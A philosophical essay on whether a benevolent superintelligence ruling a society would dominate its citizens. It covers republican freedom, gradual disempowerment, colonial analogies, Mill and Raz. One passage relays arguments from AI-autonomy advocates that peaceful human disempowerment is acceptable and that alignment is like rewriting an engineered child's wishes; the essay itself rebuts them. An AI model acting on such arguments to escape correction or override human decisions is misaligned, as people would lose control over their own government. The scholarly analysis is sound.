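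It also matters what the machine is unable to do. Sparrow moves between a machine that will not act against humanity's wishes and one that cannot act against humanity's interests, but the two can behave differently. Suppose the citizens vote to close their nuclear power stations, and the machine correctly predicts that this will make them poorer and sicker. A machine that cannot act against their interests could set the vote aside, and might have to. The citizens would then be like the colonists whose governor answers to an honest court overseas, because they would be governed well but have no control over their government. A machine that cannot override their decisions would have to close the power stations.

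A fixed character can limit a superintelligence's power, but fixed benevolence would not prevent domination. To avoid being dominated, people would need a machine that was incapable of overruling them, even for their own good.

Sparrow doubts that a machine with fixed desires would be an agent at all, that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and that doing so would be wise. The doubt about agency is the weakest. As Luck points out, most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. The doubt about wisdom is more serious, because if the machine's idea of human interests were slightly wrong, the error would be permanent. This is another reason to prefer a machine that cannot overrule people, because people could at least correct a bad decision by making a new one.

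### Ten choices

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer would reject premise 5. In their view, power reduces freedom only in proportion to the probability that someone will use it to interfere. This probability is conditional on what a person tries to do, so a woman's freedom to publish a pamphlet depends on how likely it is that someone would stop her *if she tried*, even if she doesn't intend to.

They also consider which actions a person can perform together. Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, illustrates this with a highwayman who demands "your money or your life". His victim can still keep either one, but not both. Similarly, a slave who can speak his mind or escape a beating, but not both, has lost freedom even if he keeps quiet and nobody ever beats him. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, explains that they disagree with republicans about what freedom means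 and were not attacking republican policies.

Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, say that a slave could be virtually as free as anyone else only if his master were extremely unlikely to interfere, whatever the slave did, and extremely unlikely to sell him or to die without arranging for his release. They call this scenario "mind-bogglingly unrealistic", and with human masters it is. But a superintelligence with permanently friendly motives might never tire of its subjects, sell them or die. People working on the Friendly AI problem hope to achieve something close to what Carter and Shnayderman describe.

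Suppose a citizen has ten choices that matter to her, including where to live, what to publish and whom to marry. Under human rule, there is a 2% probability for each choice that somebody would block it if she tried to make it, so the expected number of blocked choices is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. Under the AI, that probability is 0.001%, and the expected number is 10 × 0.00001 = 0.0001, which is 2,000 times smaller. Carter and Kramer also care about which choices she can make in combination. If the risks are independent, the probability that all ten are open is 0.98 to the power of ten, or about 82%, under human rule, and about 99.99% under the AI. On the probabilistic view, she is freer under the AI by both measures.

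On the republican view, she holds all ten choices by the AI's permission. Reducing the 0.001% to zero would make no difference if the AI could still block them. Under human rule, she might hold the same choices by right, because the law protects them and she has an equal share in controlling the law. Some people would still block her, but they would be breaking rules that she and her fellow citizens can enforce.

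This commits republicans to saying that she would gain freedom by moving from the AI's society to the human one, even though people there would stop her from doing what she wants far more often. They also have to show that she holds her choices by right under human rule. If Simpson is correct that citizens strong enough to resist their government can also dominate any individual, she holds all ten choices by permission in both societies. The societies then differ only in how likely she is to be stopped, which is less likely under the AI.

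Republicans have a better answer to the objection that they see masters everywhere. In Carter and Shnayderman's version, a man called Mark would count as unfree because his wife could easily stab him with a kitchen knife as he falls asleep. Their target is a theory that drops the requirement that the power be arbitrary, and a republican can answer that Mark's wife could not stab him with impunity. A superintelligence could attack with impunity, and it would be a single agent that already existed and knew its own strength. Republican theory is about this kind of power, whatever republicans should say about spouses and neighbours.

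The probabilistic view has awkward implications too. Boccacci, who defends the liberal conception of freedom, says its supporters must accept that domination can sometimes increase freedom. For example, a slave with a generous master and plenty of resources may have more freedom than she would if he released her into destitution. By the same reasoning, a people could give up its last check on its ruler and become freer, if the ruler was reliable enough.

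Kramer thinks this is the right result. In an example Boccacci retells, a giant of superior strength and intelligence is born in a village. She could subjugate everyone, but she loathes the idea and moves to distant hills. There is effectively no chance she will ever interfere, and Kramer finds it implausible that she makes the villagers unfree.

The verdict on the giant is hard to dispute, but perhaps only because she has left the village. Suppose she came back and became its only judge, treasurer and police officer, with the same gentle character and the same negligible chance of abusing her position. The villagers would be no more likely to face interference than before, yet it would no longer be strange for them to say that she ruled them. The test case resembles this second version. The change cannot matter to Carter and Kramer if the probabilities are the same. Strictly, it should not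 matter much to republicans either, since the giant could have subjugated the village from the hills. Some of the unease about AI rule may therefore come from the fact that the AI governs people, and neither theory of freedom fully explains that unease.

Boccacci proposes, as a compromise, that domination can lower the value of someone's freedom without reducing the amount. Someone who accepted this could say that the citizen has more freedom under the AI but that each part of it is worth less to her. They would then have to decide how much less, given that she has much more freedom under the AI in the example.

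That lead depends on a probability that would be very hard to establish. Rost argues that a superintelligence could anticipate and shape the measures by which people judged its record. A friendly machine would go years without interfering, but so would a hostile machine while it waited. Suppose the probability is *p* that the guarantee is false and the machine will eventually close all ten choices. The expected number of blocked choices is then about 10 × *p*, which reaches the human figure of 0.2 when *p* is 2%. On these numbers, even on the probabilistic view, anyone less than 98% sure of the guarantee should think she would be freer under human rule. Under the machine, she would also risk losing all ten choices at once.

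### Should the research stop?

Sparrow concludes that if AI research carries a real risk of producing superintelligence, people have strong reason to halt it, and that worrying about how to make AI friendly is a distraction. Luck explains the stakes by comparing them to air travel. People board planes despite the risk of a crash because the best case is a safe arrival. If the best case were a hijacking that everyone survived, they could refuse to board without working out the odds.

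But a passenger who refuses to board gives up only a trip, while people who refuse to build a superintelligence might give up cures and wealth they could get no other way. Sparrow does not show that they would be better off without these. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, and insists only that they should see the prospect as a threat. His argument therefore gives people a strong reason to stop, but they still have to weigh it against the benefits.

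In his reply to Sparrow (*AI & Society*, February 2025), Luck argues that people should accept domination by an agent good enough to interfere only when that is right, as God would be. Rost agrees with Sparrow that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate people who could not effectively contest its decisions. But he thinks societies should prepare for the possibility that prevention fails, as well as trying to prevent unsafe development. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) argues that domination is already present in advertising and social media algorithms, and in the power of the companies behind them. If he is right, halting work on superintelligence would leave a good deal of domination by AI companies in place.

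Rost's position is more convincing than Sparrow's claim that friendliness is a distraction. A slave who cannot escape has good reason to care whether his master is kind. If a halt to development might fail because some government or company carries on in secret, people have the same reason to care whether the resulting machine is friendly. Research on friendliness would be a distraction only if it made a halt less likely, for instance by reassuring people that the danger was under control. That could happen, but it is a political claim that the theory of freedom does not establish.

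Sparrow also overreaches when he ends by asking whether anyone should research AI at all. His premises concern machines that humans could not check, so they don't apply to a program that reads X-rays. They support a halt only to work that might produce a machine beyond human control. This narrower proposal has considerable public support. Rost reports that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, had gathered more than 133,000 signatures for a statement calling for international action against uncontrolled superintelligence, and that the House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026.

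## Can an AI system dominate anyone, or only the people behind it?

Sparrow's argument assumes that a machine can be a master. Most republicans hold that only an agent, something that acts on its beliefs and desires, can dominate people. A flood can take more options away from a farmer than a landlord could, but the river does not literally dominate her, because it has no will for her to depend on. If AI systems are like the river in this respect, the people who live under them have no master, except perhaps whoever builds or runs the systems.

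*Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram 2022) argues that republicans should want automated systems to replace official discretion, provided that citizens control the rules and can contest the results. Its examples include cameras that issue traffic tickets and algorithms that decide on bail. When the law lets police officers search anyone they reasonably suspect, officers have a good deal of choice about whom to stop, and pedestrians depend on how they use it. An automated system that applies a rule, by contrast, has no will or moods of its own, and nobody has to show it deference.

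This is plausible for a traffic camera. In a footnote, Sparks and Jayaram accept that people could fittingly blame a highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, but they consider this scenario remote from their concerns. That scenario is much closer to the test case.

### Agents, plans and knowledge

Pettit's 2026 draft does not discuss AI, but its account of agency is general enough to apply to machines. A system is an agent if it can reliably, if not always, achieve a goal in varied circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. On a generous reading even a thermostat qualifies, since it registers the temperature and keeps a room at 20 degrees in summer and winter. Agency in this sense is easy to have, and it does not by itself give a system power over anyone.

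Pettit also distinguishes agents that make plans from agents that only follow ready-made ones. A local council that wants to keep the public safe can work out what to do about almost any danger. The lifeguards it hires have ready-made plans for a few emergencies, such as a swimmer with cramp in deep water. In earlier work, Pettit denied that a team like the lifeguards had a will. In the draft, he sets that restriction aside and allows that either kind of agent can dominate. The lifeguards would dominate beachgoers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

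So an AI system could dominate people without making its own plans, but it would need some latitude. A camera that tickets every car crossing the line on red cannot choose which drivers to let off, so the power over drivers lies with whoever can change its rule. The AI in the test case does have latitude, because it has to deal with droughts, riots and lawsuits that nobody wrote a plan for, and whether it carries out an election result depends on its own goals and conclusions.

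Dominators must also know that they have the means to interfere. The AI in the test case could hardly run the courts and the security forces without an accurate picture of what it controls. Other systems might not meet this condition. Suppose an AI handles most of a country's payments and could cut off a journalist's money, but has never represented this as an option. On Pettit's view, it does not dominate her yet. Kolodny replies that such powers tend to come to light. This reply is even stronger for AI than for people, because a user could point out the possibility in a one-line message. Keeping a system ignorant of its power would therefore not reliably protect anyone's freedom.

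### Does a master have to be conscious?

A sceptic might say that a machine without subjective experience has no will, however cleverly it behaves. Whether that is right depends on which conditions for domination require consciousness.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung measures how much of an agent something is by how far it pursues goals, acts without prompting, affects the world without help, plans ahead, and acts for reasons. None of these five requires consciousness by definition. Acting for reasons is the most demanding, but Dung holds that a system can do it if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. He admits that this is controversial. He also leaves open whether anything could in fact score as highly as possible on all five without being conscious.

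Pettit requires an agent to pursue goals and follow or make plans, and these requirements concern what the agent can do. A council meets them, and hardly anyone thinks a council has experiences beyond those of its members. The members are conscious, so the example does not prove that something with no consciousness anywhere in it could dominate anyone. But it is hard to see what their experiences add to the council's power. If unconscious machines took all the seats and made decisions the same way, the residents would be no better protected.

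Being aware of one's power can mean having a conscious experience, as the phrase seems to suggest, or just having information that can guide action. Pettit includes the condition because someone ignorant of their power can't interfere, and that reason supports only the second meaning.

Republicans hold that interference must be more or less intentional, and intention is the hardest condition of domination to separate from consciousness. If only conscious beings have intentions, an unconscious machine could ruin people's lives without interfering with them in this sense, just as a river could. Republicans have good reason to resist this conclusion. Kolodny thinks the state has a will because it "makes decisions and takes actions in coordinated and structured ways", and an AI ruler would do that too. Its subjects could also petition it, bargain with it and try to keep its favor, which would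 make no sense with a river.

### One AI rules

Kolodny thinks the state has a will, but he denies that anyone could be its inferior. In his view, subordination holds only between individual natural persons who have a genuine relationship with each other. Ranking a person below a collective body would be "a kind of category mistake". He suggests that people's distaste for inferiority is a legacy of the pecking orders of other social animals. Citizens can still object to being inferior to officials, because "when the robes and badges are stripped away" the state is other people.

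In the test case, no person rules. The citizens might fear the AI or feel grateful for its restraint, which Kolodny counts as ways of submitting to someone's power, but they would have no superior. AI rule would even remove a complaint they had against their human rulers. Sparks and Jayaram cite Kolodny's favourable remarks about inherited laws. People have no continuing social relations with the dead, so living under their laws does not make anyone their inferior. Sparks and Jayaram think the same is true of automated systems.

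The comparison suits a fixed rule better than it suits the AI in the test case, which can respond to whatever a citizen does and which no parliament can remove. A citizen who lives under a statute from 1850 need not wonder what the legislators who passed it will want next year, because they are dead, and her parliament can repeal it.

In *Political Equality and Algorithmic Rule*, Müller (2023) rejects the idea that automation ends subordination. Algorithms that decide who gets parole or welfare limit how some people can wield power over others, but the people who deploy them keep that power. This is a good answer as long as someone can switch off or reprogram the system. It does not help with the test case, where no human can do either, so Kolodny's theory still implies that the citizens are not the AI's inferiors.

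Pettit agrees that nobody can be inferior to a collective body, but he thinks the main complaint is about vulnerability rather than rank. Words such as "master" and "despot" describe someone with power over others, and people under a despot will object more to being vulnerable to him than to ranking below him. On the republican view, any agent with a will can dominate, including a company or a state, and the view does not exclude machines. Kolodny accepts that being subject to such an alien power may be objectionable, but he thinks being inferior to another person is more clearly so.

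Suppose a man rules one town and an AI rules another. The towns have the same laws, the rulers are equally gentle, and no one can remove either of them. People in the man's town have a grievance that the others lack, since he is one of them and has no better claim to rule than any other resident. Kolodny's theory explains this grievance well, and a reader who cares only about inferiority should find the AI's rule less troubling than the man's. But people in both towns have their liberties only by their ruler's permission, and those under the AI are no more secure because their ruler is not human. The republican complaint therefore applies to both towns.

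### Ruling through machines

The people behind many AI systems can still change or stop them. Sparks and Jayaram accept that such systems can be tools of domination. If a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, and customers cannot influence the bank or contest its decisions, the algorithm just carries out the bankers' will.

Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, argues more broadly that developers and deployers of AI in sectors such as healthcare dominate the people their systems affect, partly because they make the important decisions. The systems are also opaque, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for what the systems do. And the structure of society strengthens the developers' position and makes it harder for everyone else to challenge them.

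Suppose a hospital uses a commercial system to decide which patients see a specialist first. The company that makes it can change the ranking overnight. Neither a patient who drops down the list nor her doctor can find out why, and the law gives them no way to object. The company may never misuse this power. Maas argues that neither making systems easier to explain nor voluntary consultation with the people affected would be enough to prevent domination. Republican theory supports her, because a patient can learn from an explanation how the company used its power, but the company still has that power.

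How exposed people are to domination also depends on whether they can leave the relationship. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett held in his early work that someone who can easily leave a relationship probably depends on it too little to be dominated. If the hospital could switch to another supplier next week, the company would have little power over it. The patient cannot choose the supplier, so she is more exposed to the company's power than the hospital is.

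Hamilton argues that algorithms can change people's behaviour without anyone interfering. In his example, a man shopping online for an engagement ring has to hide his browsing so that targeted advertisements on other devices do not spoil the surprise. By itself this is a weak case of domination, because he can easily avoid the problem and his basic liberties are safe. Hamilton's political cases are stronger. Technology companies can influence elections, and states struggle to hold them to account because they operate across borders and change their products so fast. If a state cannot hold these companies to account, it cannot protect its citizens from them.

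The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes warehouse and delivery workers whose boss is an algorithm. It assigns their work, and those who miss its targets have their hours cut or are dismissed, usually with no way to contest the decision. The encyclopedia suggests that this may be mastery without a dominating agent. But if the company chose the algorithm and can overrule it, the company can count as the master under an agent-based theory. Its managers can know they have this power without foreseeing each dismissal.

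Automation makes it harder to know whom to blame. Sparks and Jayaram think blame helps make official power tolerable, because a judge who sentences someone is also open to that person's resentment. The further a designer is from a decision, the more easily she can say she could not have foreseen it, and sometimes she will be right. Workers then lose one of their few informal checks on the company, while the company keeps its power over them. The company might eventually lose that power if its managers could no longer run the warehouse without the algorithm or tell whether the algorithm's decisions were good.

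### When no one is in charge

If this happened in enough organisations, humans could lose their influence without any person or machine taking it from them. Jan Kulveit and colleagues named this process in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. Suppose that in one city, separate AI systems screen job applicants, set rents, approve loans and choose the news people read. Different firms own them, and any firm that went back to slower human staff would lose its customers. No single system or owner could defy the city council, yet the residents, including the councillors, can no longer do much to change how the city works.

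An agent-based theory of domination requires a dominator, and AI systems might count as one if they formed a team. Like the racist customers in Pettit's café, they would dominate a resident if each could rely on the others to support it against her. Together they could then take away her job, her flat and her credit, and they would dominate her even if they never did so. AI systems that exchange messages quickly might form such a team more easily than people do, and the residents might not notice. If the systems cannot rely on one another, no agent dominates the residents, although they may be at risk of domination.

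The residents keep the arrangement going by using it, but it doesn't follow that they could end it by stopping. Pettit criticizes the sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie for arguing that if a people sustains a despot by obeying him and paying his taxes, it must be able to stop. The people may have no shared plan for stopping, and the firms in the city are in a similar position.

Pettit allows that people can have a complaint even when nobody dominates them. When a new technology makes their hard-earned skills worthless without anyone intending it, for example, they can complain to the state if it could help them and does not. On this view, there can be an injustice without an offender, but only if someone could put things right. This accounts well for the early stages of the city's decline. Later, when the council can no longer change anything either, the residents have lost the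 most but have nobody left to complain to, and can only blame earlier councils for letting it happen.

Structural theories locate domination in social arrangements. Gädeke (2020) argues in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* that an ordinary mugger, whom the police will arrest if they catch him, does not dominate his victims, because his power is only an opportunity. But in a society that tolerates men who mug women, he does dominate the women he sees in the park. His power over them depends on norms that countless other people, whom Gädeke calls peripheral agents, keep up. Even a woman who avoids men altogether lacks equal standing because of those norms. Gädeke calls this systemic domination. She reads Pettit as implying that the woman only risks being dominated.

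In the city, employers and officials might come to treat a human objection as worthless whenever it conflicts with a system's output. The residents would lack what Gädeke calls normative authority, the standing to help shape and interpret the norms they live by, even though no one ruled them. An agent-based theory has trouble describing this loss. Gädeke's theory does not imply that every shared practice is wrong. Language constrains its speakers, but all of them can usually help change its rules, whereas the residents can no longer help change the rules of their city.

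Still, the theory does not fit the city perfectly. The structures Gädeke describes empower some people while disempowering others, whereas in the city everyone may lose power, including the firms' owners. She also treats status as a practice among humans, so she sets aside the case of a deity or an alien too powerful for humans to control. Her theory is therefore of little use for understanding a single AI that no longer needs human support, which agent-based theories explain best.

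The nineteenth-century labour republicans may be a better guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they saw domination in the structure of capitalist society, because workers without land or tools had to find a master, even if no particular employer had power over them yet. It also reports that William Clare Roberts reads Marx as saying that market forces dominate producers by driving out anyone who does not make what is most profitable. People can challenge the market only by competing in it, which strengthens it. The firms in the city face the same pressure, since any firm that rehires its human staff goes under. When a firm buys a better AI system, it pushes its rivals to do the same.

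A critic can reply that people have no more complaint of domination against market forces than against the weather. Defenders of structural domination answer that, unlike the weather, markets and laws result from human activity and could have been different. This shows that a market can be unjust, but not that it dominates anyone. If anything that humans made and nobody controls can dominate people, domination is almost everywhere and the complaint is much weaker. The analogy with the kind master's slave also fails, because nobody in the city could interfere with the residents at will.

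The residents' loss is closer to what Bales calls disenfranchisement. It is serious and may be a wrong, but the argument from the kind master does not show that it is one. Drift could still lead to domination by removing people's means of resisting any company or AI system that later gained power over them. In the test case, drift has already led to domination, because it ended with one system that could set aside any election.

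### Could people be the masters?

If AI systems have enough agency to dominate people, perhaps people can also dominate them. The owners of an AI system can often copy it, delete it or rewrite its goals, while even a Roman master could not rewrite his slave's desires.

An AI system could be enough of an agent to dominate people and still have no claim against being dominated itself. For the purposes of his draft, Pettit accepts Kolodny's assumption that domination matters only when its victims are natural persons. A company can dominate its customers, but on this assumption a government's domination of the company matters only because of its effect on people such as the company's staff.

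The comparison with companies is limited because an AI system has no members, so any claims it has must be its own. Calling humans "natural" persons does not show that an AI system has no claims. Whether it has any depends on what gives a being such claims. If settled preferences are enough, an unconscious AI system might have claims. If consciousness is necessary, it matters whether full agency is possible without consciousness, a question Dung leaves open.

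Some advocates of AI autonomy argue that the peaceful disempowerment of humans may be acceptable. People would keep their rights and property, live well and share power with AI systems, but their relative wealth and influence would shrink, eventually to a very low level. Similarly, landowning aristocrats lost their dominance during the Industrial Revolution, but many stayed rich. Nobody thinks children should be denied adult freedoms because some of them will become powerful, and the advocates see no reason to treat a sufficiently sophisticated AI differently just because its mind is not biological.

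The advocates also ask us to imagine parents who have a child genetically engineered to serve them and who rewrite any independent wish she develops. Most people would be horrified, but the advocates think researchers attempt something similar when they try to align AI with human preferences. The advocates accept that caution is sensible, and would extend freedoms gradually and restrict AI systems that behaved dangerously.

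Republicans should grant much of this. Being content would not make the engineered child free. If a prisoner cannot free himself by learning to enjoy prison, his jailers cannot free him by making him enjoy it. So if AI systems have claims against domination, making them eager to serve does not satisfy those claims.

However, someone can be freed from a master without being given power over others. A child who grows up gets the same liberties as other adults. If she also acquired the power to set aside elections, her parents and everyone else would have good reason to object. The republican objection to AI rule would apply equally to a human with the same power, so it does not discriminate against artificial minds.

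The power the aristocrats lost was largely power over other people, so their example is less reassuring than it looks. Where they became equal citizens, they could still defend themselves through laws they helped to control. People in the test case have lost that protection. The advocates' peaceful future might preserve it if humans could still enforce their rights even with very little influence. If they could not, and AI systems respected those rights only by choice, humans would be in the same position as the kind master's slave.

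Sharing liberties equally with AI systems would also be difficult. For Pettit, basic liberties must be choices that everyone can exercise at the same time. If a system could make a million copies of itself before an election and each copy could vote, human votes would have almost no effect on the result. Protection against deletion on a whim would be easier to reconcile with everyone else's liberties.

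A harder problem is that people who can reliably shut down a very capable AI system have it at their mercy, but if they give up that power, they may be at its mercy. Human equals avoid this by living under laws that none of them controls alone. This works partly because no individual is strong enough to defy everyone else, but a superintelligence might be. If it also had claims of its own, there might be no arrangement under which neither side had a master. That would give republicans a further reason not to create a superintelligence, which would have no complaint if it were never created.

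## What does a people lose when something wiser governs it?

Each citizen in the test case can complain that she has her liberties only by the system's permission. The citizens may also have a complaint that they can make only together, because as a people they have lost collective self-government, meaning effective control over their own laws and common affairs.

To separate the two complaints, suppose the engineers had built the system so that it cannot interfere with anyone's basic liberties. People speak, worship, move house and change jobs by right. But the system makes the final decision on everything they decide in common, such as where to build a dam, what schools teach and which treaties to sign. Individuals can still complain, because laws on these subjects restrict some of each person's choices, but a complaint about a dam is far less serious than a slave's complaint about her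 master. So if the citizens have still lost something serious, most of the loss must concern what they used to do together.

### Can a people be wronged?

Some theorists of self-determination reject Pettit's assumption that dominating a group matters only because of how it affects individuals. They think a political community is an agent in its own right, and that overriding its decisions wrongs it much as overriding a person's decisions wrongs her.

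In *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015), the political theorist Anna Stilz takes a position between these. She imagines that in 2011 France overthrew Gaddafi, annexed Libya, governed it justly and gave every Libyan the same rights as any other French citizen, including the vote. She also supposes that France and Libya had first held a joint referendum on the annexation, in which every Libyan had an equal vote but the much larger French electorate decided the result. Stilz thinks the annexation would still be objectionable because Libya had no separate say. A person's right to vote does not settle which group she should be voting in, so the Libyans' claim to decide as Libyans is more than the sum of their individual rights to vote.

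This is compatible with Pettit's assumption. An orchestra can complain if someone locks the hall, even though no violinist can complain that she is unable to play a symphony by herself. Playing the symphony is valuable to each player, although they can only do it together. Self-government could be valuable in the same way. If it is, one can think that a people can be wronged without believing in a collective mind, but one still has to explain what is so good about governing together.

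### Colonial rule at its best

The closest human precedent for the test case is a well-run colony. Defenders of empire often argued that the rulers were more competent and that their subjects benefited. The United States, for example, said its occupation of the Philippines was a means to the inhabitants' well-being and happiness. From 1919, the League of Nations' Permanent Mandates Commission required annual reports from the ruling powers and publicised abuses. The commission, often staffed by former colonial administrators, acted on the inhabitants' behalf but gave them no control, like the honest overseas court that could dismiss a colonial governor.

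Most colonial rule was far worse than this. In the Congo Free State, the private property of King Leopold of Belgium, officials held families hostage until the men delivered their quota of wild rubber, and up to half the population died. We can condemn that without a theory of self-government, but it is harder to judge a colony that does what its defenders promised.

Stilz thinks most people would object even to that colony. She explains why by distinguishing two interests people have in their institutions. As "takers", they want institutions that protect their rights and serve them well. As "makers", they want to create and sustain those institutions themselves. A state works only because ordinary people pay taxes, obey the law, cooperate with the police and expect one another to do the same. When they do this willingly, they are making the state together, and an equally just foreign government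 would be no substitute.

Stilz sets two main conditions for this. The state must protect basic rights, including the freedom to form and express opinions, and most citizens must actually affirm their cooperation. Ireland elected members to the British Parliament from 1801, and France gave adult Algerians full citizenship in the 1950s, but both peoples remained alienated from the states that had conquered them. In Hawaii, by contrast, American plantation owners overthrew the queen in 1893, but conditions improved, and 93% of voters later supported statehood. Stilz holds that any reason to restore Hawaii's independence had lapsed by then.

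In Stilz's account, much depends on how the subjects regard their rulers. Lea Ypi, in *What's Wrong with Colonialism*, argues instead that colonialism is wrong because it creates and upholds a political association that denies its members equal and reciprocal terms. The inequality can lie in how the parties set the terms or in the terms themselves. Ypi compares benign colonialism to a second forced marriage. A woman's parents force her to marry a drunkard who rules the household harshly. They realise their mistake and force her to marry a richer, more sophisticated man. He is a better husband, but again she had no say in whom she married or how they would live.

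People born in France don't consent to being its citizens either, so Ypi has to explain why ordinary states are not also like forced marriages. She compares their citizens to children in a family, who did not choose the household but will one day take responsibility for running it.

*The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism* (2018) discusses Laura Valentini's objection that Ypi leaves it unclear who should be equal to whom. If individuals should be equals, France could put things right by giving every Libyan a vote. Ypi accepts that this can eventually happen, and she thinks the residents of Guadeloupe and Martinique, who are now full French citizens, suffer no continuing injustice. If whole peoples should be equals, the account covers only groups organised enough to act as one. The people in the test case have a parliament, so this restriction would not exclude them.

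### When the ruler is not another people

Ypi's account fits the test case only in part. Nobody conquered the citizens, who handed over their powers one at a time, so the start of the arrangement doesn't look like a forced marriage. But they may not have understood what they were giving up. Ypi describes the Treaty of Waitangi, between the British Crown and Maori leaders. In the English text the chiefs gave up sovereignty, but in the Maori text they gave up only the government of their land and kept the unqualified exercise of their chieftainship. If the citizens thought they were appointing an efficient administrator and later found that they could not dismiss it, they made a similar mistake, even if nobody deceived them.

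The present terms are unequal, since the system can override the people's decisions but not the reverse. However, Ypi's complaint is that an association denies equality to its members, and an AI system may not be a member. If it is only part of the machinery of government, all the members are human and have the same rights. Ypi's comparison with the family is more helpful. Children put up with having no say because they will get one later, whereas the citizens in the test case will never be in charge.

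On Stilz's account, the citizens have no complaint if they affirm the arrangement. They might affirm it, since they have no history of conquest to resent and their grandparents may have designed the system. Stilz does not require full democracy, so long as people can speak freely and nobody has manipulated them into approving. She admits that some people do not care about being makers. Albert Einstein reportedly compared his relationship with his state to one with a life insurance company, and Stilz concedes that if most people felt that way, the objections to a reformed empire would be much weaker.

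Her reasons for valuing affirmation give the citizens more to complain about than her conditions suggest. She values it because willing citizens can truthfully see the state as their own work. But the system in the test case needs little of their cooperation, so even citizens who are fond of the state are not what keeps it going.

On the other hand, the people still make their country's laws, at least for now. Stilz says she would feel disrespected if a dean overruled her department's choice of a new colleague, even in favour of the candidate she had wanted. The AI has never overruled the people like this. Many deans could overrule a department, and professors still regard the appointments they make as their own, which suggests that an unused veto takes away fairly little of what people want from making their own decisions. The professors' position is more secure than the people's, though,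 because a university can replace a dean who abuses the power.

In one respect, the test case is easier for Stilz than a colony is. Miller argues that theories like hers cannot explain which people is entitled to govern itself without tacitly relying on a shared political identity. That problem is pressing when a theorist must decide whether the Libyans or the Scots should have their own state. In the test case, the borders have not changed, and the people that lost control is the one that used to have it.

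Colonial rule was also insulting. Weltman discusses Agrawal and Buchanan, who stress that colonisers regarded the people they ruled as similar to children. Weltman denies that this was the fundamental wrong, because some obviously wrongful colonialism does not involve that attitude. If the insult were the whole problem, rule by a superintelligence might be less objectionable than rule by an empire, because the colonisers were wrong to think themselves superior, whereas a superintelligence really would be far more capable than its subjects. Since they could not complain that it underestimated them, its subjects would have to argue that its superiority did not entitle it to rule.

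### Mill's good despot

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill considers a ruler of this kind when he attacks the old saying that despotism would be the best form of government if people could be sure of a good despot. For the sake of argument, he grants that the despot would pass good laws, administer justice well and keep taxes light. He points out that this is a lot to grant, because the despot would have to know what every branch of the administration was doing in every district, and a king has only twenty-four hours in a day. An AI system that can run thousands of copies of itself does not have this limit on its time.

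Mill's main objection to a good despot is what his rule does to his subjects. One man "of superhuman mental activity" would manage all the affairs of a passive people. Hardly anyone thinks hard about a question when the answer will have no effect, so people's intelligence would shrink to fit their private business. Their sympathies would shrink too, because someone with nothing to do for her country stops caring about it. Mill even considers a good despot worse than a bad one in an advanced country. He says the mild rule of Augustus left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius.

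These objections concern people's character, and their welfare once that character has weakened. Sparrow has similar worries about people who live at a machine's mercy. But Mill sees that a ruler could avoid much of the damage by keeping its subjects busy with public affairs. He imagines a despot who allows a free press and elected councils, holds his power in reserve, and lets government go on "as if the people really governed themselves". This is almost the test case, and Mill accepts that it would remove a considerable part of the evil.

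Mill thinks the arrangement could not last. Eventually, most people would oppose something the monarch wanted. If he gave way, he would in effect have become a constitutional king. If he refused, he would start a conflict that he was bound to lose. Mill assumes that a determined people is stronger than its king, but it would not be stronger than the AI. The AI could give way every time, indefinitely, and still have the power to refuse.

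Mill adds that people under this restrained despot could never forget that they held their liberties on sufferance. They would be "legally slaves, though of a prudent, or indulgent, master". A republican could make the same objection, which does not depend on anyone becoming lazy or stupid. Mill does seem to be thinking partly of how the subjects would feel, since he says they could never forget their position. But he mentions this objection only as one defect of an unstable compromise, and most of his argument is about improving the people.

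An argument that rests on improvement can justify despotism. Mill confines his claim about good despots to countries "at all advanced in civilisation". In *On Liberty*, he accepted despotism over peoples he called barbarians, provided it aimed to improve them. He spent most of his career at the East India Company, which ruled much of India. If self-government is valuable because it develops people's faculties, a ruler that developed them faster would have a strong claim to govern. A superintelligence might then have as good a claim to rule humanity as Mill thought Britain had to rule India.

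### Experts and bosses

Political theorists call rule by those who know best "guardianship". Rost credits the political scientist Robert Dahl with the most sustained modern critique of it. Dahl argued that guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than anyone could realistically have, and that no identifiable group had ever shown the necessary competence. This is a strong argument against rule by professors or generals, but a superintelligence might have the knowledge, and the test case assumes that it also governs well. Anyone who still objects needs an argument that would apply even to a perfect guardian.

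The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone has a right to command because she knows best. A doctor may know which diet would lengthen her neighbour's life, but that does not entitle her to impose it on him. Likewise, an AI's wisdom does not by itself entitle it to rule.

For Estlund, expertise does not justify a distribution of power unless that distribution is also acceptable from every qualified point of view. In *Power and Equality*, Viehoff (2019) explains that Estlund favours democracy because it avoids "invidious comparisons", which single out some citizens as fit to rule others. Rule by the educated depends on such a comparison, but rule by an AI does not, because it puts no citizen above any other. If an AI's rule were acceptable from every qualified point of view, Estlund's theory would allow it, and on Viehoff's reading there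 would be nothing to regret about the loss of equal power. The condition is demanding, since an AI's rule would fail it if people could reasonably doubt the system's judgement or hold that no machine should govern them, but it could in principle be met.

The best argument for obeying the AI comes from Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority. Raz holds that an authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Suppose a woman wants to pay her fair share towards flood defences but cannot work out how much that is. Her own estimates are usually wrong by about £300, and the tax office's by about £30. If she pays what the office asks for, she comes closer to paying her fair share. The AI in the test case could offer this kind of help with almost everything, and following it would be no more degrading than using a good map.

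Raz limits the argument to matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. A tax bill is such a matter, but choosing a husband probably is not. A people may also face choices that are more important to make for itself, such as what to put in its constitution or how to teach the history of its wars. Rost notes that the argument also requires people to be able to judge the authority's record for themselves, which may be impossible when a ruler is far more capable than its subjects.

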